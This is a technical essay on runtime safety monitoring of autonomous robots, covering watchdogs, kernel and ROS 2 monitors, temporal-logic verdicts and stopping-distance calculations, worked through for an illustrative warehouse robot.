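# Monitoring autonomous machines at run time: software monitors, safety controllers and sensor-based detection, and what they miss together

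## The machine, its hazards and the layers that watch it

An autonomous machine chooses and carries out its own movements without a person steering it. Examples are warehouse robots, inspection vehicles and factory arms that work from camera images. Engineers test these machines and analyse their designs before release, but a robot's surroundings change, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) points out that nobody can predict every run at design time. So engineers also fit runtime monitors. A runtime monitor observes a machine while it operates and checks whether a stated condition holds, for example that the robot keeps a certain distance from people.

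A robot can carry several layers of this kind of protection. Software monitors run on the robot's own computers and check the programs and messages there. A simple, verified backup controller takes over when the main controller is no longer trustworthy. A safety PLC (programmable logic controller) is an industrial computer certified to detect its own faults and command a safe state when it finds one. Anomaly detectors raise an alarm when sensor data or internal signals differ from a record or prediction of normal operation.

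These layers receive different signals and can give different commands. Whether they are enough depends on the machine and what can go wrong with it. The example here is a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm. It drives between shelves at up to 1.5 m/s, lifts containers off the shelves and sets them down elsewhere. People walk in the same aisles.

### Once round the control loop

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a closed loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its environment, models select actions from those measurements, controllers turn the actions into commands, and actuators move the body as commanded. The movement changes the scene, and the sensors measure it again.

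The warehouse robot's sensors are a laser scanner, cameras and encoders that count the turns of the wheels and joints. Perception software uses their raw data to estimate where the robot and the obstacles are and which object on the shelf is the right container. Planning software uses these estimates to choose a route, an order of tasks and a path for the arm. Part of the planning software may be a learned policy, which is a controller (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. Motion control then converts the plan into wheel speeds and joint movements many times a second, and the drives (the motors with their power electronics and brakes) produce the force.

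Gao and colleagues note that a machine's body and environment keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target that was right when the planner chose it can be out of date when the arm gets there.

The layers attach to this loop at different points. Software monitors read what passes between perception, planning and motion control, and can also check whether those programs are running. A backup controller sits between the main controller and the drives so that it can replace the main controller's commands with its own. The safety PLC largely bypasses the robot's main computer. It has its own inputs, such as an emergency-stop button or a certified laser scanner, and its own wires to the drives. Its program consists of safety functions. Each is one specified protective action, such as "stop the drives when the light curtain is interrupted", and machinery standards grade it by how rarely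 it fails dangerously. Anomaly detectors can attach almost anywhere that data flows, including camera images, motor currents and signals inside a neural network.

All of this monitoring happens while the robot is moving. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robot arms, calls this stage execution-time safety. It separates this stage from checks on the plan before any movement and from methods that shape the actions a policy proposes before the robot commits to them. The survey also notes that the stages depend on one another. For example, a policy may output an estimate of its own uncertainty, but this helps only if the downstream monitor can interpret it.

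### "The operating system" means two places

Robot engineers sometimes speak of monitors inside the robot's operating system. The phrase is ambiguous, mostly because many research and industrial robots run on software called ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Software of this kind is usually called middleware. The *About ROS* page of the ROS 2 documentation states that ROS 2 is not an operating system in the strict sense and describes it as "plumbing" that carries camera data to a processing program, or commands from a planner to a motor controller. *A look at the Robot Operating System* (Lalancette, 2025) calls it a software development kit.

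ROS 2 runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux or Windows. *AUTOSAR AP and ROS 2 Collaboration Framework* (2025) describes a ROS 2 application in three layers, with the developers' code on top, the middleware in the middle and the operating system at the bottom. *ROS*, the paper that introduced the original system, explains that ROS leaves process management (starting and stopping programs) and scheduling (sharing out processor time) to the host operating system and provides a communications layer above it.

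A monitor can run in the middleware or in the host operating system, and it gets different information in each. In ROS 2, a robot's programs, called nodes, publish messages on named channels called topics. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2* that a developer can observe any topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system. This makes it easy to add a monitor to an existing robot. When a node goes silent, however, a monitor in the middleware can detect only that the messages have stopped. A monitor in the host operating system can check whether the node's process still exists and whether it is getting any processor time.

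*The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) concludes that predictable timing in ROS 2 depends on both how the application executes its code and how the middleware delivers the data. Macenski and colleagues acknowledge that the asynchronous exchange of messages between nodes makes deterministic execution harder to achieve. A monitor that must raise an alarm within a fixed time has the same difficulty as the programs it checks.

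### Five hazards

Five things that can go wrong with the warehouse robot cover most of the distinctions that matter:

1. It drives into a person.
2. It moves its arm while driving, so that the arm sweeps through space that the route planner assumed to be empty.
3. Its planning program freezes while the wheels are turning.
4. Its brakes have worn, and it needs more distance to stop than its software assumes.
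5. It correctly carries out a harmful task. Someone orders it to set a container down at a certain spot; the container leaks a flammable liquid, and the spot is beside a heater.

A real hazard analysis is much longer. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot of the same build, an industrial mobile platform with a lightweight arm. For each step of its tasks, they asked what would happen if the step came late, was incomplete or did not happen at all. In one entry, the arm's path to its home position does not account for keeping the box level, and parts fall on a person. The analysis produced 100 entries with some degree of harm, from which the group derived 13 invariants, conditions that must always hold. One invariant rules out the moving-arm hazard by requiring the arm to stay within the platform's footprint while the platform moves.

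The frozen planner and the worn brakes are faults because in each case a component no longer does what its designers specified. An engineer can look for signs of this, such as a missing message or weak deceleration.

In the case of the leaking container, no component of the robot is faulty. The cameras find the right object, the planner finds a clear route, and the arm sets the container down gently and upright where it was ordered to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in robots, states that "a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective". A monitor that compares each component with its specification will detect no problem.

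A robot may drive into a person because its laser scanner has failed, or because someone steps out from behind a shelf closer than the robot can stop, even though the scanner works perfectly. When the arm moves during a drive, the hazard usually results from how components interact. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built a simulated robot of this type from standard ROS 2 packages, Nav2 for driving and MoveIt 2 for the arm. The two frameworks are independent, but the rule about driving with a folded arm depends on their combined state, so each can perform exactly as documented while the robot breaks the rule. The researchers therefore put the rule in an outside monitor, which rejected new arm movements during a drive and required no changes to either package.

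A fault, as the term is used here, is a component's departure from its own specification. A broader definition would include design errors, and one could argue that somebody made one in this case. Masson and colleagues count development faults among the threats to an autonomous robot, along with physical faults, uncertain perception and adverse situations. The narrower definition is more practical for judging monitors because it separates hazards that leave a trace in some component from hazards that somebody has to anticipate and write down as a rule.

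### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs an observable signal, a decision rule, a response and a deadline to be useful against a hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists these among the things each monitored condition should specify. It also lists the assumption behind the check and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event, both of which are easier to forget.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models in charge of a humanoid robot keep to safety rules. For example, when the battery falls below 15%, the robot must begin to sit down within 10 seconds and refuse further movement commands. This requirement includes a signal (the battery level), a rule (the 15% threshold), a response (sitting down) and a deadline (10 seconds), and a monitor is useless if any of the four is missing.

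*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a more elaborate monitor used in a working factory. A neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of each of two zones around a workstation is occupied. The outer zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone is occupied. The monitor intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload material. The paper presents it as a research prototype and states that it is not a certified safety system, which matters if someone proposes such a monitor as the only protection.

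For the warehouse robot, the four parts might look as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Hazard | Signal | Decision rule | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into a person | Distance from the laser scanner | Distance is below stopping distance plus a margin | Brake | Brakes act within 0.3 s of detection |
| Arm moves while driving | Wheel speed, arm position, new arm commands | Wheels turn and the arm is not folded, or is about to unfold | Reject the arm command, or brake | Before the arm leaves the robot's footprint |
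| Planning program freezes | Time since the planner's last message | No message for 0.2 s | Brake | Before the robot reaches the end of the path it last checked |
| Worn brakes | Deceleration during ordinary stops | Deceleration is below the value the software assumes | Lower the top speed, call maintenance | Before the next emergency stop |
| Leaking container beside a heater | Nothing in the usual signals; perhaps a gas sensor, a thermal camera or stock records | "No leaking container near a heat source", if anyone has written it | Keep hold of the container and call a person | Before the gripper opens |

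Monitoring is weakest in the last row, and better electronics alone would not fix that. The robot's usual signals don't indicate that gas is leaking or that a heater is dangerous near a leak. Even with a gas sensor, the monitor would need a rule written by someone who had foreseen this situation.

Nothing dangerous happens while the brakes wear, and each stop may look normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for monitoring gradual degradation as well as sudden violations, because safety margins can shrink over many events, none of which counts as a failure.

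### Working out the deadline

For the first hazard the deadline follows from mechanics. Let v be the robot's speed, t the time from detection until the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The robot then travels

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stands still. At 1.5 m/s, with 0.3 s from detection to braking and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it covers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m before the brakes act and 2.25/3 = 0.75 m while braking. Together that is 1.20 m. A monitor that detects a standing person at 1.3 m prevents the collision, and the same monitor at 1.1 m does not, although it raises a perfectly correct alarm.

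Faster software can shorten only the distance the machine travels before it starts to brake. If engineers halve the reaction time to 0.15 s, the total stopping distance drops to about 0.98 m. Halving the speed instead reduces it to about 0.41 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 1.5 m/s, no monitor, however fast, can stop the machine before it reaches a person who appears less than 0.75 m ahead.

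The 1.20 m also rests on assumptions, and each can fail:

- The clock starts at detection. A scanner that delivers ten scans a second can take up to 0.1 s to register a person at all, which adds up to 0.15 m.
- The person stands still. The whole stop lasts 1.3 s, and someone who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.95 m in that time, so that the two need 3.15 m between them.
- The brakes are good. If wear halves the deceleration, the robot needs 1.95 m. To stop within 1.20 m again it would have to drive at no more than about 1.1 m/s.

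The load belongs in the same list: *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that tools and payloads change a robot's braking distance.

A threshold set for one machine does not carry over to another. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* requires its humanoid to slow to 30% of maximum speed when a person is closer than 1.0 m and to stop moving when the person is closer than 0.5 m. These rules would take effect too late for the warehouse robot at full speed. Even if it braked as hard as it could from 1.0 m away, it would reach a standing person at almost 0.8 m/s. If it started braking only at 0.5 m, it could stop in time only from a speed of about 0.85 m/s or less. The benchmark also forbids movement commands after the camera disconnects, but it allows 500 ms for this because the language model runs on a remote server. At full speed, the warehouse robot travels 0.75 m in that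 time.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that, in general, the time from detection to response must be shorter than the time it takes for the hazard to become unrecoverable. The time available is a fraction of a second for a person in the aisle and may be days for worn brakes. For the container, it depends on when the gripper opens, so a monitor that is too slow for one hazard can be adequate for another.

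### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong, as when the scanner picks up a reflection from a sheet of plastic film and the robot stops in an empty aisle. A missed detection is an unsafe event that triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late to help. Late alarms are easy to miscount as successes. By the arithmetic above, an alarm raised 1.1 m from a standing person is too late, so it counts as a missed detection.

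An alarm can be correct and still be inconvenient. The factory monitor slowed the robot whenever workers came to load material, and people were in the zone each time. Such interruptions delay production, but they result from the rule and are not evidence of a fault in the detector.

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A monitor that constantly raises an alarm misses no hazard, but it also keeps the robot from moving. Masson and colleagues therefore require a set of safety rules to be both safe, meaning that the robot cannot reach a catastrophic state, and permissive, meaning that it can still reach the states that are not catastrophic. Their method places a margin in front of each forbidden state. If the arm must be folded above a certain speed, the monitor treats a somewhat lower speed as a warning state and brakes the platform or locks the arm, depending on the rule.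 A wider margin gives the response more time but makes the monitor interrupt harmless work more often.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines caution by comparison with an ideal monitor, M*, which assigns to every sequence of observations τ a risk that a safety violation is imminent. A monitor M is cautious if M*(τ) ≤ M(τ) for every sequence, so it may overestimate the ideal monitor's risk but never underestimates it. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about the machine, because it relies on observations that do not match the system's actual state exactly; a person behind a shelf, for example, can produce the same scan as an empty aisle.

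### Where an alarm should lead

The response to an alarm is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, the condition it should be in when something is wrong. For most machines that means standing still with the power off. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) applies this idea to robot arms, treating a fully stopped arm as safe. Every intended movement is paired with a braking movement, and the arm may proceed only after a check that the braking movement would still end safely.

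Stopping is conventionally treated as the safe response, but it isn't always safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which tested a separate, formally verified safety system on a nuclear inspection robot, warns that a robot may stop in a hazardous location. The humanoid with the low battery has to sit down, because it would fall over if it lost power while standing. The warehouse robot can stop safely in most aisles, but not across a fire exit. If it stops beside the heater with the leaking container in its gripper, it causes the harm that stopping was meant to prevent.

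### Detecting, preventing, recovering

People use "monitoring" for three activities. Detecting means establishing that a condition no longer holds, preventing means keeping an unsafe action from taking effect, and recovering means returning the machine to a condition from which it can work again. For the first two, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites the common terms runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact, and runtime enforcement, which blocks or edits unsafe actions.

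A monitor that only subscribes to a topic receives a copy of each message, while the original still reaches the motor controller. To prevent anything, a monitor has to be in the command's path or have another way to stop the robot, such as the software emergency stop that Lalancette describes, a ROS 2 service with access to the physical stop hardware. Being in the path is not enough by itself because, as Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out, a monitor can suppress a robot's progress reports on a movement without affecting the movement. To stop a task that the arm software has already accepted, the monitor has to request its cancellation.

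The monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks some conditions before each robot action, when it can still prevent the action, and others afterward, when it can only detect the result. If any condition is violated, the robot halts and the monitor rejects every further action, so the planner cannot override the halt. This prevents further harm but leaves the robot where it stopped, even if it is blocking an aisle.

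Recovery is a separate task from detection and prevention. If the arm moves during a drive, the monitor's log shows the movement, and rejecting the arm command would have prevented it. To recover, the robot has to stop, fold the arm and check that it is folded before driving on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that recovery restore the conditions the task depends on before work resumes, and that designers limit the number of automatic attempts, because repeated attempts add contact, wear and delay. In the container example, all of this has to happen before the gripper opens, because afterwards the liquid keeps warming even if the robot detects its mistake and stops.

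## Placing monitors in the operating system and the robot's software

The frozen planner is the easiest of the warehouse robot's five hazards to monitor, because a frozen program stops sending messages. Checking a collision rule requires the robot's speed and its distance from a person, and checking the rule about the moving arm requires the state of two programs at once. Software monitors therefore range from a counter that has no information about the robot to programs that evaluate logical formulas over streams of messages.

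### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A hardware watchdog timer is a circuit, in or beside the processor, that counts down independently of software. The program must reset the count before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the count runs out, and the circuit restarts the processor or switches an output.

A robot can keep moving while its computer restarts, because Linux can take many seconds to boot and some motor controllers hold the last speed they received. The drives therefore need their own timeout, so that they brake when no new speed command has arrived for, say, 0.1 s.

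A heartbeat is the software counterpart of a hardware watchdog. A program sends a short message at regular intervals, and a supervisor program raises an alarm when the message fails to arrive. Engineers often combine the two by having the supervisor collect heartbeats from perception, planning and motion control, and reset the hardware watchdog only while all of them are arriving on time. If the supervisor hangs, the watchdog timer expires.

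The choice of timeout depends on the robot's stopping distance. If the supervisor allows 0.2 s between the planner's messages and the planner freezes just after sending one, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.30 m before the alarm and another 1.20 m before it stops. The path the planner last checked must therefore extend at least 1.50 m ahead. Halving the timeout shortens this distance by 0.15 m, but the robot will also stop more often when the planner is only slow.

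A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is running. If the planner sends its heartbeat from a separate thread, the messages continue while the thread that computes paths is stuck. The planner should instead send the heartbeat at the end of each planning cycle, with the cycle number and the time of the laser scan it used. The supervisor can then also detect a planner that keeps reissuing an old path, but not one that computes a wrong path on time.

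### Checks inside the kernel

When a program is late but not frozen, the operating system's kernel is a good place to look for the cause, because it decides which thread runs at each moment. Linux has included runtime verification since version 6.0, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *RV and the deadline scheduler* (2025). The Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* explains that the runtime verification monitors use tracepoints, which are marked places in the kernel's code that report when execution passes them. The monitor compares the resulting sequence of events with a specification.

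Some of the monitors check real-time threads, which the kernel runs ahead of other threads because their work has a deadline. The Linux kernel documentation's *Real-time application monitors* describes one that reports page faults. A page fault occurs when a thread accesses memory that the kernel hasn't prepared yet, and preparing it can delay a motion controller considerably. The monitor's whole rule is "always (RT imply not PAGEFAULT)". Two other monitors look for priority inversion, in which an urgent thread waits for a less urgent one. This would happen on the warehouse robot if motion control needed a map that a logging program had locked.

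These monitors are mainly for developers. The page-fault monitor can miss a design flaw if the memory happens to be ready during the test, so the Linux kernel documentation recommends deliberately putting the machine under memory pressure. A clean result from a lightly loaded robot is weak evidence of how it will behave after ten hours of work.

Another monitor, called nomiss, checks whether threads with a reserved share of processor time run to completion before their deadlines. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a thread counts as complete if it goes to sleep, yields the processor or uses up its reserved time. If a motion-control thread has reserved 5 ms but needs 6 ms in a crowded aisle, the kernel suspends it with the calculation unfinished, and nomiss still counts the thread as complete. A heartbeat sent at the end of each calculation would reveal the problem.

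The Linux kernel documentation's *Runtime Verification Monitor Synthesis* shows three possible reactions to a violation: trace output, a reaction supplied by the user, and a kernel panic. A panic halts the operating system and every program running on it, including the one steering the robot. If the robot is moving, a panic is acceptable only if the drives brake when commands stop arriving.

### The second scheduler

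Even when the kernel runs a thread on time, the thread may execute the wrong function first. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of scheduling in ROS 2 programs. The kernel schedules threads, and within a thread, a part of ROS 2 called the executor chooses among callbacks, the functions that respond to a message or a timer.

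The default executor collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each to the end, and looks for new ones only after finishing the set. A callback that becomes ready in the meantime has to wait, even if it has a higher priority than those still in the set. The set contains at most one instance of each callback, however many messages have arrived for it.

A monitor should run in its own process, with a priority high enough that the planner can't starve it. Suppose instead that a monitor checks the planner's heartbeat every 50 ms but shares a single-threaded executor with an image-processing callback that takes 300 ms. The check can then come 300 ms late, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.45 m in that time. If the monitor shares the executor with the planner and a planning callback never returns, the monitor never runs again and can't detect the freeze.

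Casini and colleagues report that newer versions of ROS 2 skip timer callbacks when the executor is running too late. A monitor that measures time by counting its own timer callbacks will undercount time when the computer is overloaded, so it should read a clock instead. Their survey describes releases from 2020 to 2024. Developers of the later Jazzy release have moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival, so an engineer who upgrades ROS 2 has to measure the monitor's delays again.

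### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Engineers use heartbeats and deadlines to check whether programs run. To check what the programs do, they need rules about sequences of events, such as "the arm never moves during a drive". Runtime verification checks one execution of a system against such a rule, written in a formal language. The record of the execution so far is called a trace.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for the rules, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". If zone stands for "the robot is in the forbidden zone" and ¬ for "not", then G ¬zone is the rule that the robot never enters the zone.

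LTL formulas describe traces without an end, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, set out a definition of the verdict that goes back to Bauer and colleagues. For a rule φ and a finite trace u, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if every infinite continuation of u violates φ;
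- undecided, in all other cases.

Four rules for the warehouse robot behave quite differently under this definition. The arrow means "implies", and ≤60 s sets a time limit.

| Rule | Formula | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the zone | G ¬zone | No | Yes, when it enters |
| The robot eventually arrives | F arrived | Yes, when it arrives | No |
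| Every order eventually leads to an arrival | G (order → F arrived) | No | No |
| Every order leads to an arrival within 60 s | G (order → F≤60 s arrived) | No | Yes, 60 s after an order without an arrival |

Once the robot has entered the zone, no later behaviour can undo the violation, so the monitor can report it immediately. If the robot has stayed outside for a year, the verdict is still undecided because the robot may enter tomorrow. Rules of this type are called safety properties. By contrast, the rule "eventually arrives" is satisfied once the robot arrives, but no finite trace can refute it, because a robot that has stood in an aisle for three hours could still set off in the fourth.

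The third rule never receives a verdict. Amjad and colleagues give a short proof for rules of this form. Any finite trace can be followed by endless requests with no answer, which violates the rule, or by endless answers, which satisfies it, so no finite trace is conclusive.

Such rules are common in practice. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues, who examined 97 formulas from a collection of widely used specification patterns and found that the monitor always remains undecided for 43 of them. An engineer can easily write a natural-sounding requirement whose monitor will never raise an alarm.

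A time limit solves this, because the monitor can check after 60 s whether the robot has arrived. The limit has drawbacks, though. Someone has to justify the 60 s, and a robot that correctly waits behind a pallet truck for 61 s will trigger an alarm. The monitor also needs a clock event to trigger the check. If it evaluates the rule only when a message arrives, and the robot's programs have all stopped sending messages, it won't detect that the 60 s have passed.

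For some rules, a verdict is possible at first but can become impossible later. One example is the rule "the robot's second action is a self-test, or it returns to the charger again and again forever". If the second action is a self-test, the rule is permanently satisfied. If it isn't, the rule depends on whether the robot keeps returning to the charger forever, which no finite trace can confirm or refute. Bauer and colleagues called a trace "ugly" if no verdict is possible after it. Amjad and colleagues prove that ugly traces don't occur for both safety properties and properties that a finite trace can confirm, or for any combination of these with "and" and "or". Rule writers can use this as a practical test, but it guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. The robot may never do anything that triggers one.

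Researchers have also tried to make undecided verdicts more informative. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a logic with four verdicts, in which a safety property that has not been violated so far is "presumably true" and a goal that has not been reached is "presumably false". Fischer replaces "undecided" with a prediction and a degree of confidence. His monitor treats the system as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and needs a lower bound on the probability of any transition. Its prediction is certain to become correct eventually, but not by any fixed time. Such a prediction may be useful for judging whether a fleet of robots keeps completing its orders, but a monitor that protects a person in the aisle needs a rule with a deadline.

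The main consequence for anyone reviewing a robot's logs is that a lack of alarms does not mean the monitor returned "true". A monitor that enforced G ¬zone for a month without an alarm returned "undecided" the whole time.

### Measuring how close the robot came

Signal temporal logic (STL) can show whether the robot missed a person by a metre or by a centimetre, which an LTL verdict can't. It works with measured quantities and real time, and assigns each rule a number called its robustness. A positive value means the rule holds with that much to spare, and a negative value means the robot has broken it by that much.

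The calculation follows the structure of the formula. A condition f(t) > 0 has robustness f(t). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over an interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

For the warehouse robot, let d be the distance to a standing person and v the speed. With this robot's figures, the stopping distance is s(v) = 0.3v + v²/3. With a margin of 0.20 m, the collision rule for a period of 1.5 s is

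G[0, 1.5 s] ( d(t) − s(v(t)) − 0.20 > 0 ).

Suppose that the robot approaches the person and slows down too gently:

| Time | Speed v | Distance d | Stopping distance s(v) | d − s(v) − 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.5 m/s | 2.60 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.85 m | 1.20 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.18 m | 0.84 m | 0.14 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.9 m/s | 0.65 m | 0.54 m | −0.09 m |

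The robustness over these samples is the smallest value in the last column, −0.09 m, so the robot has broken the rule by 9 cm. It can still avoid the person because it needs 0.54 m to stop and has 0.65 m. The rule includes a margin beyond the stopping distance, and the robot has used up only part of it. The falling values also gave a warning a second earlier, when the rule still held. Paltrinieri and Ferrando mention RTAMT, a tool that monitors STL rules in this quantitative way and connects to ROS.

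The number is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If worn brakes need 1.95 m to stop the robot from full speed, the monitor would still compute a seemingly safe 0.45 m after 0.5 s, when the correct value is −0.30 m and the robot can no longer stop in time. A monitor that takes two samples per second may also detect a violation almost half a second after it began.

Engineers also have to scale different quantities before combining them in one rule. If a rule requires a distance of more than 0.5 m and an arm angle within 0.1 radians, the "and" compares metres with radians, and the smaller number doesn't necessarily indicate the more urgent problem.

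### Rejecting and cancelling goals

To enforce such rules, a monitor has to intercept the messages between the robot's programs. ROSRV, published in 2014, did this for the first version of ROS. According to Paltrinieri and Ferrando, it checks the intercepted commands and messages against formal safety and security rules. Later tools built on the idea, and one of them, SOTER, is a runtime-assurance architecture that adds a backup controller.

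ROSMonitoring, which Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended, generates a monitor that intercepts messages and sends each event to a separate program, called the oracle, which evaluates the rules. The monitor waits for the oracle's verdict, then forwards or blocks the message. Because the oracle is separate, engineers can change the rule language without changing the part that handles ROS 2.

The two researchers used three rules to coordinate the arm and the wheels of their simulated robot:

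- P1: G (nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)). A drive may begin only if the arm is folded or in a compact carrying position (∨ means "or").
- P2: G (arm_request → ¬navigation_active). During a drive, the monitor rejects new arm movements.
- P3: G (gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active). During a drive, it also rejects requests to open the gripper.

All three are safety properties, so a single request can violate them. In one test, the robot was carrying a box over five metres and was ordered to open its gripper after two. It dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued driving. The researchers ran two such scripted scenarios, which tested refusals under P2 and P3. The arm was already in a permitted position when each drive began, so the monitor never had to refuse a drive under P1.

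The way ROS 2 handles long tasks makes it harder to block an unsafe request. ROS 2 treats a long task, such as a drive or an arm movement, as an "action". A client program sends a goal, a server program accepts or rejects it, and progress reports and a result follow. ROS 2 implements each action with three services and two topics, and a shared identifier links the messages that belong to one goal.

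The monitor answers an unsafe goal request with a rejection, because the client would keep waiting if the request were simply dropped. Once the server has accepted a goal, suppressing messages no longer stops the movement, so the monitor sends the server a cancellation with the goal's identifier and then tells the client that the goal was rejected. If a progress report reveals the violation, the monitor tries to cancel the goal and suppresses the report. In both cases the server has to carry out the cancellation, so even a correctly formed one has no effect if the arm's server program has hung.

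The formulas themselves also leave a gap. Suppose the arm receives an order to unfold while the robot stands still. P2 permits it. If a drive request arrives before the joints have moved noticeably, the arm still measures as folded, so P1 permits the drive, and the arm then unfolds while the wheels turn. A fourth rule could require that no arm movement is active when a drive begins, or the monitor could check the joint positions throughout the drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando acknowledge the general problem that an action can satisfy the rules at its start and break them later, and give the example of a robot that has finished grasping a fixed handle and is still holding it when a drive begins.

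### The cost of waiting for a verdict

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay with a deliberately simple task, in which the server computes short Fibonacci sequences. They varied the number of client-server pairs, the number of goals and the length of the sequences, which gave 7,600 conditions, and ran each one five times with and without the monitor. The monitor slowed the task by a median factor of 6.52. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 8.77 s with the monitor and 0.88 s without it.

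The actions finished within a few milliseconds, so any fixed delay would make these factors large. The absolute delay is more informative. With a single client-server pair, the monitor added about 5 to 8 ms per action. A five-metre drive at 1.5 m/s takes at least 3.3 s, so 8 ms would lengthen it by about 0.25%.

However, 8 ms is too small a budget for a real drive. The oracle in the benchmark approved every event without evaluating any rule, and evaluating a real rule would add time. The delay also grows with the traffic. For the longest sequences, the median over all configurations was 16.8 ms per action, and a navigation program may send progress reports for minutes. The researchers issued the goals one after another and did not measure how simultaneous goals delay each other, although all of a monitor's messages share a single connection to the oracle.

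For safety, the worst-case delay matters more than the median, and this design sets no obvious upper limit on delay. The monitor waits for the oracle before it forwards anything, including a request to cancel a goal. If the oracle hangs, an operator's ROS 2 request to cancel a drive could hang too. The emergency stop therefore needs a separate path, and the oracle needs a timeout that triggers a defined response.

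In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022) suggest limiting the overhead by choosing which rules to monitor. They begin with a tree diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the faults and attacks that could cause it. Engineers remove the branches they have already verified by other means and assign an observable event to every remaining node except the root. They then derive the rules from the tree's structure, so that an "and" gate, for example, becomes a rule that several events must all occur, in any order. This method also reveals hazards that have no observable event, such as the leaking container.

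### What the proof of a stop rule covers

ROSMonitoring relies on its own software being correct. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis addressed this problem in *Safe-ROS* by mathematically verifying parts of their inspection robot's safety system. The system enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

The safety system has two parts, an agent and an interceptor. The agent is a small program with a single plan. If it believes that an obstacle is too close, it issues a stop command and records the belief that the robot has stopped. The interceptor normally forwards speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but after a stop command it replaces them with zero speed.

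For the agent, the researchers used a model checker, a tool that examines every possible execution of a program in advance. They proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This property has the same form as "every order eventually leads to an arrival", on which no monitor can ever reach a verdict. A model checker can prove it because it doesn't have to wait for an execution to end. For the interceptor, the researchers wrote a model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the model outputs zero speed whenever a stop is requested and otherwise passes the command on unchanged.

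This result falls well short of showing that the robot stops in time. The requirement was an immediate stop, but the model checker can't express explicit times, so the researchers changed "immediately" to "eventually". The proof concerns the agent's beliefs, and the agent's plan adds the belief "stopped" right after issuing the command, without measuring wheel speed. The proof also uses abstract beliefs in place of the laser data, so it doesn't cover sensing errors. The researchers did not verify ROS, the operating system or the software container around the programs. They state these limits and present the system as a proof of concept.

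The interceptor on the robot is a Python program, but the proof applies to the Dafny model of it, which differs slightly from the paper's text. In the text, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. In the model, a stop remains in force until a message explicitly withdraws it. If the agent crashes just after stopping the robot, the robot therefore stays still in the model but drives on according to the text.

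In both versions, the interceptor forwards speed commands unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashes before any obstacle appears, the robot drives without protection. An engineer could fix this with a heartbeat, a signal that the agent must keep sending for the robot to be allowed to move. The robot would then stop if the agent crashed, the connection broke or the computer became overloaded. Stopping isn't always safe, but it is usually better than driving without protection.

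In the laboratory, Benjumea and her colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped each time it detected one within the threshold. That is good evidence for their robot under those conditions. Whether 5 cm is enough for another machine depends on its speed and brakes. With the warehouse robot's figures, contact is avoidable only if

0.3v + v²/3 ≤ 0.05,

which gives a speed of at most about 0.14 m/s, less than a tenth of its normal speed. Above about 0.17 m/s, the robot covers the 5 cm within its 0.3 s reaction time and hits the obstacle before the brakes act at all. At 1.5 m/s, the whole distance takes a thirtieth of a second. This calculation applies the rule to the illustrative warehouse robot and is no claim about the inspection robot, which has its own speed and brakes.

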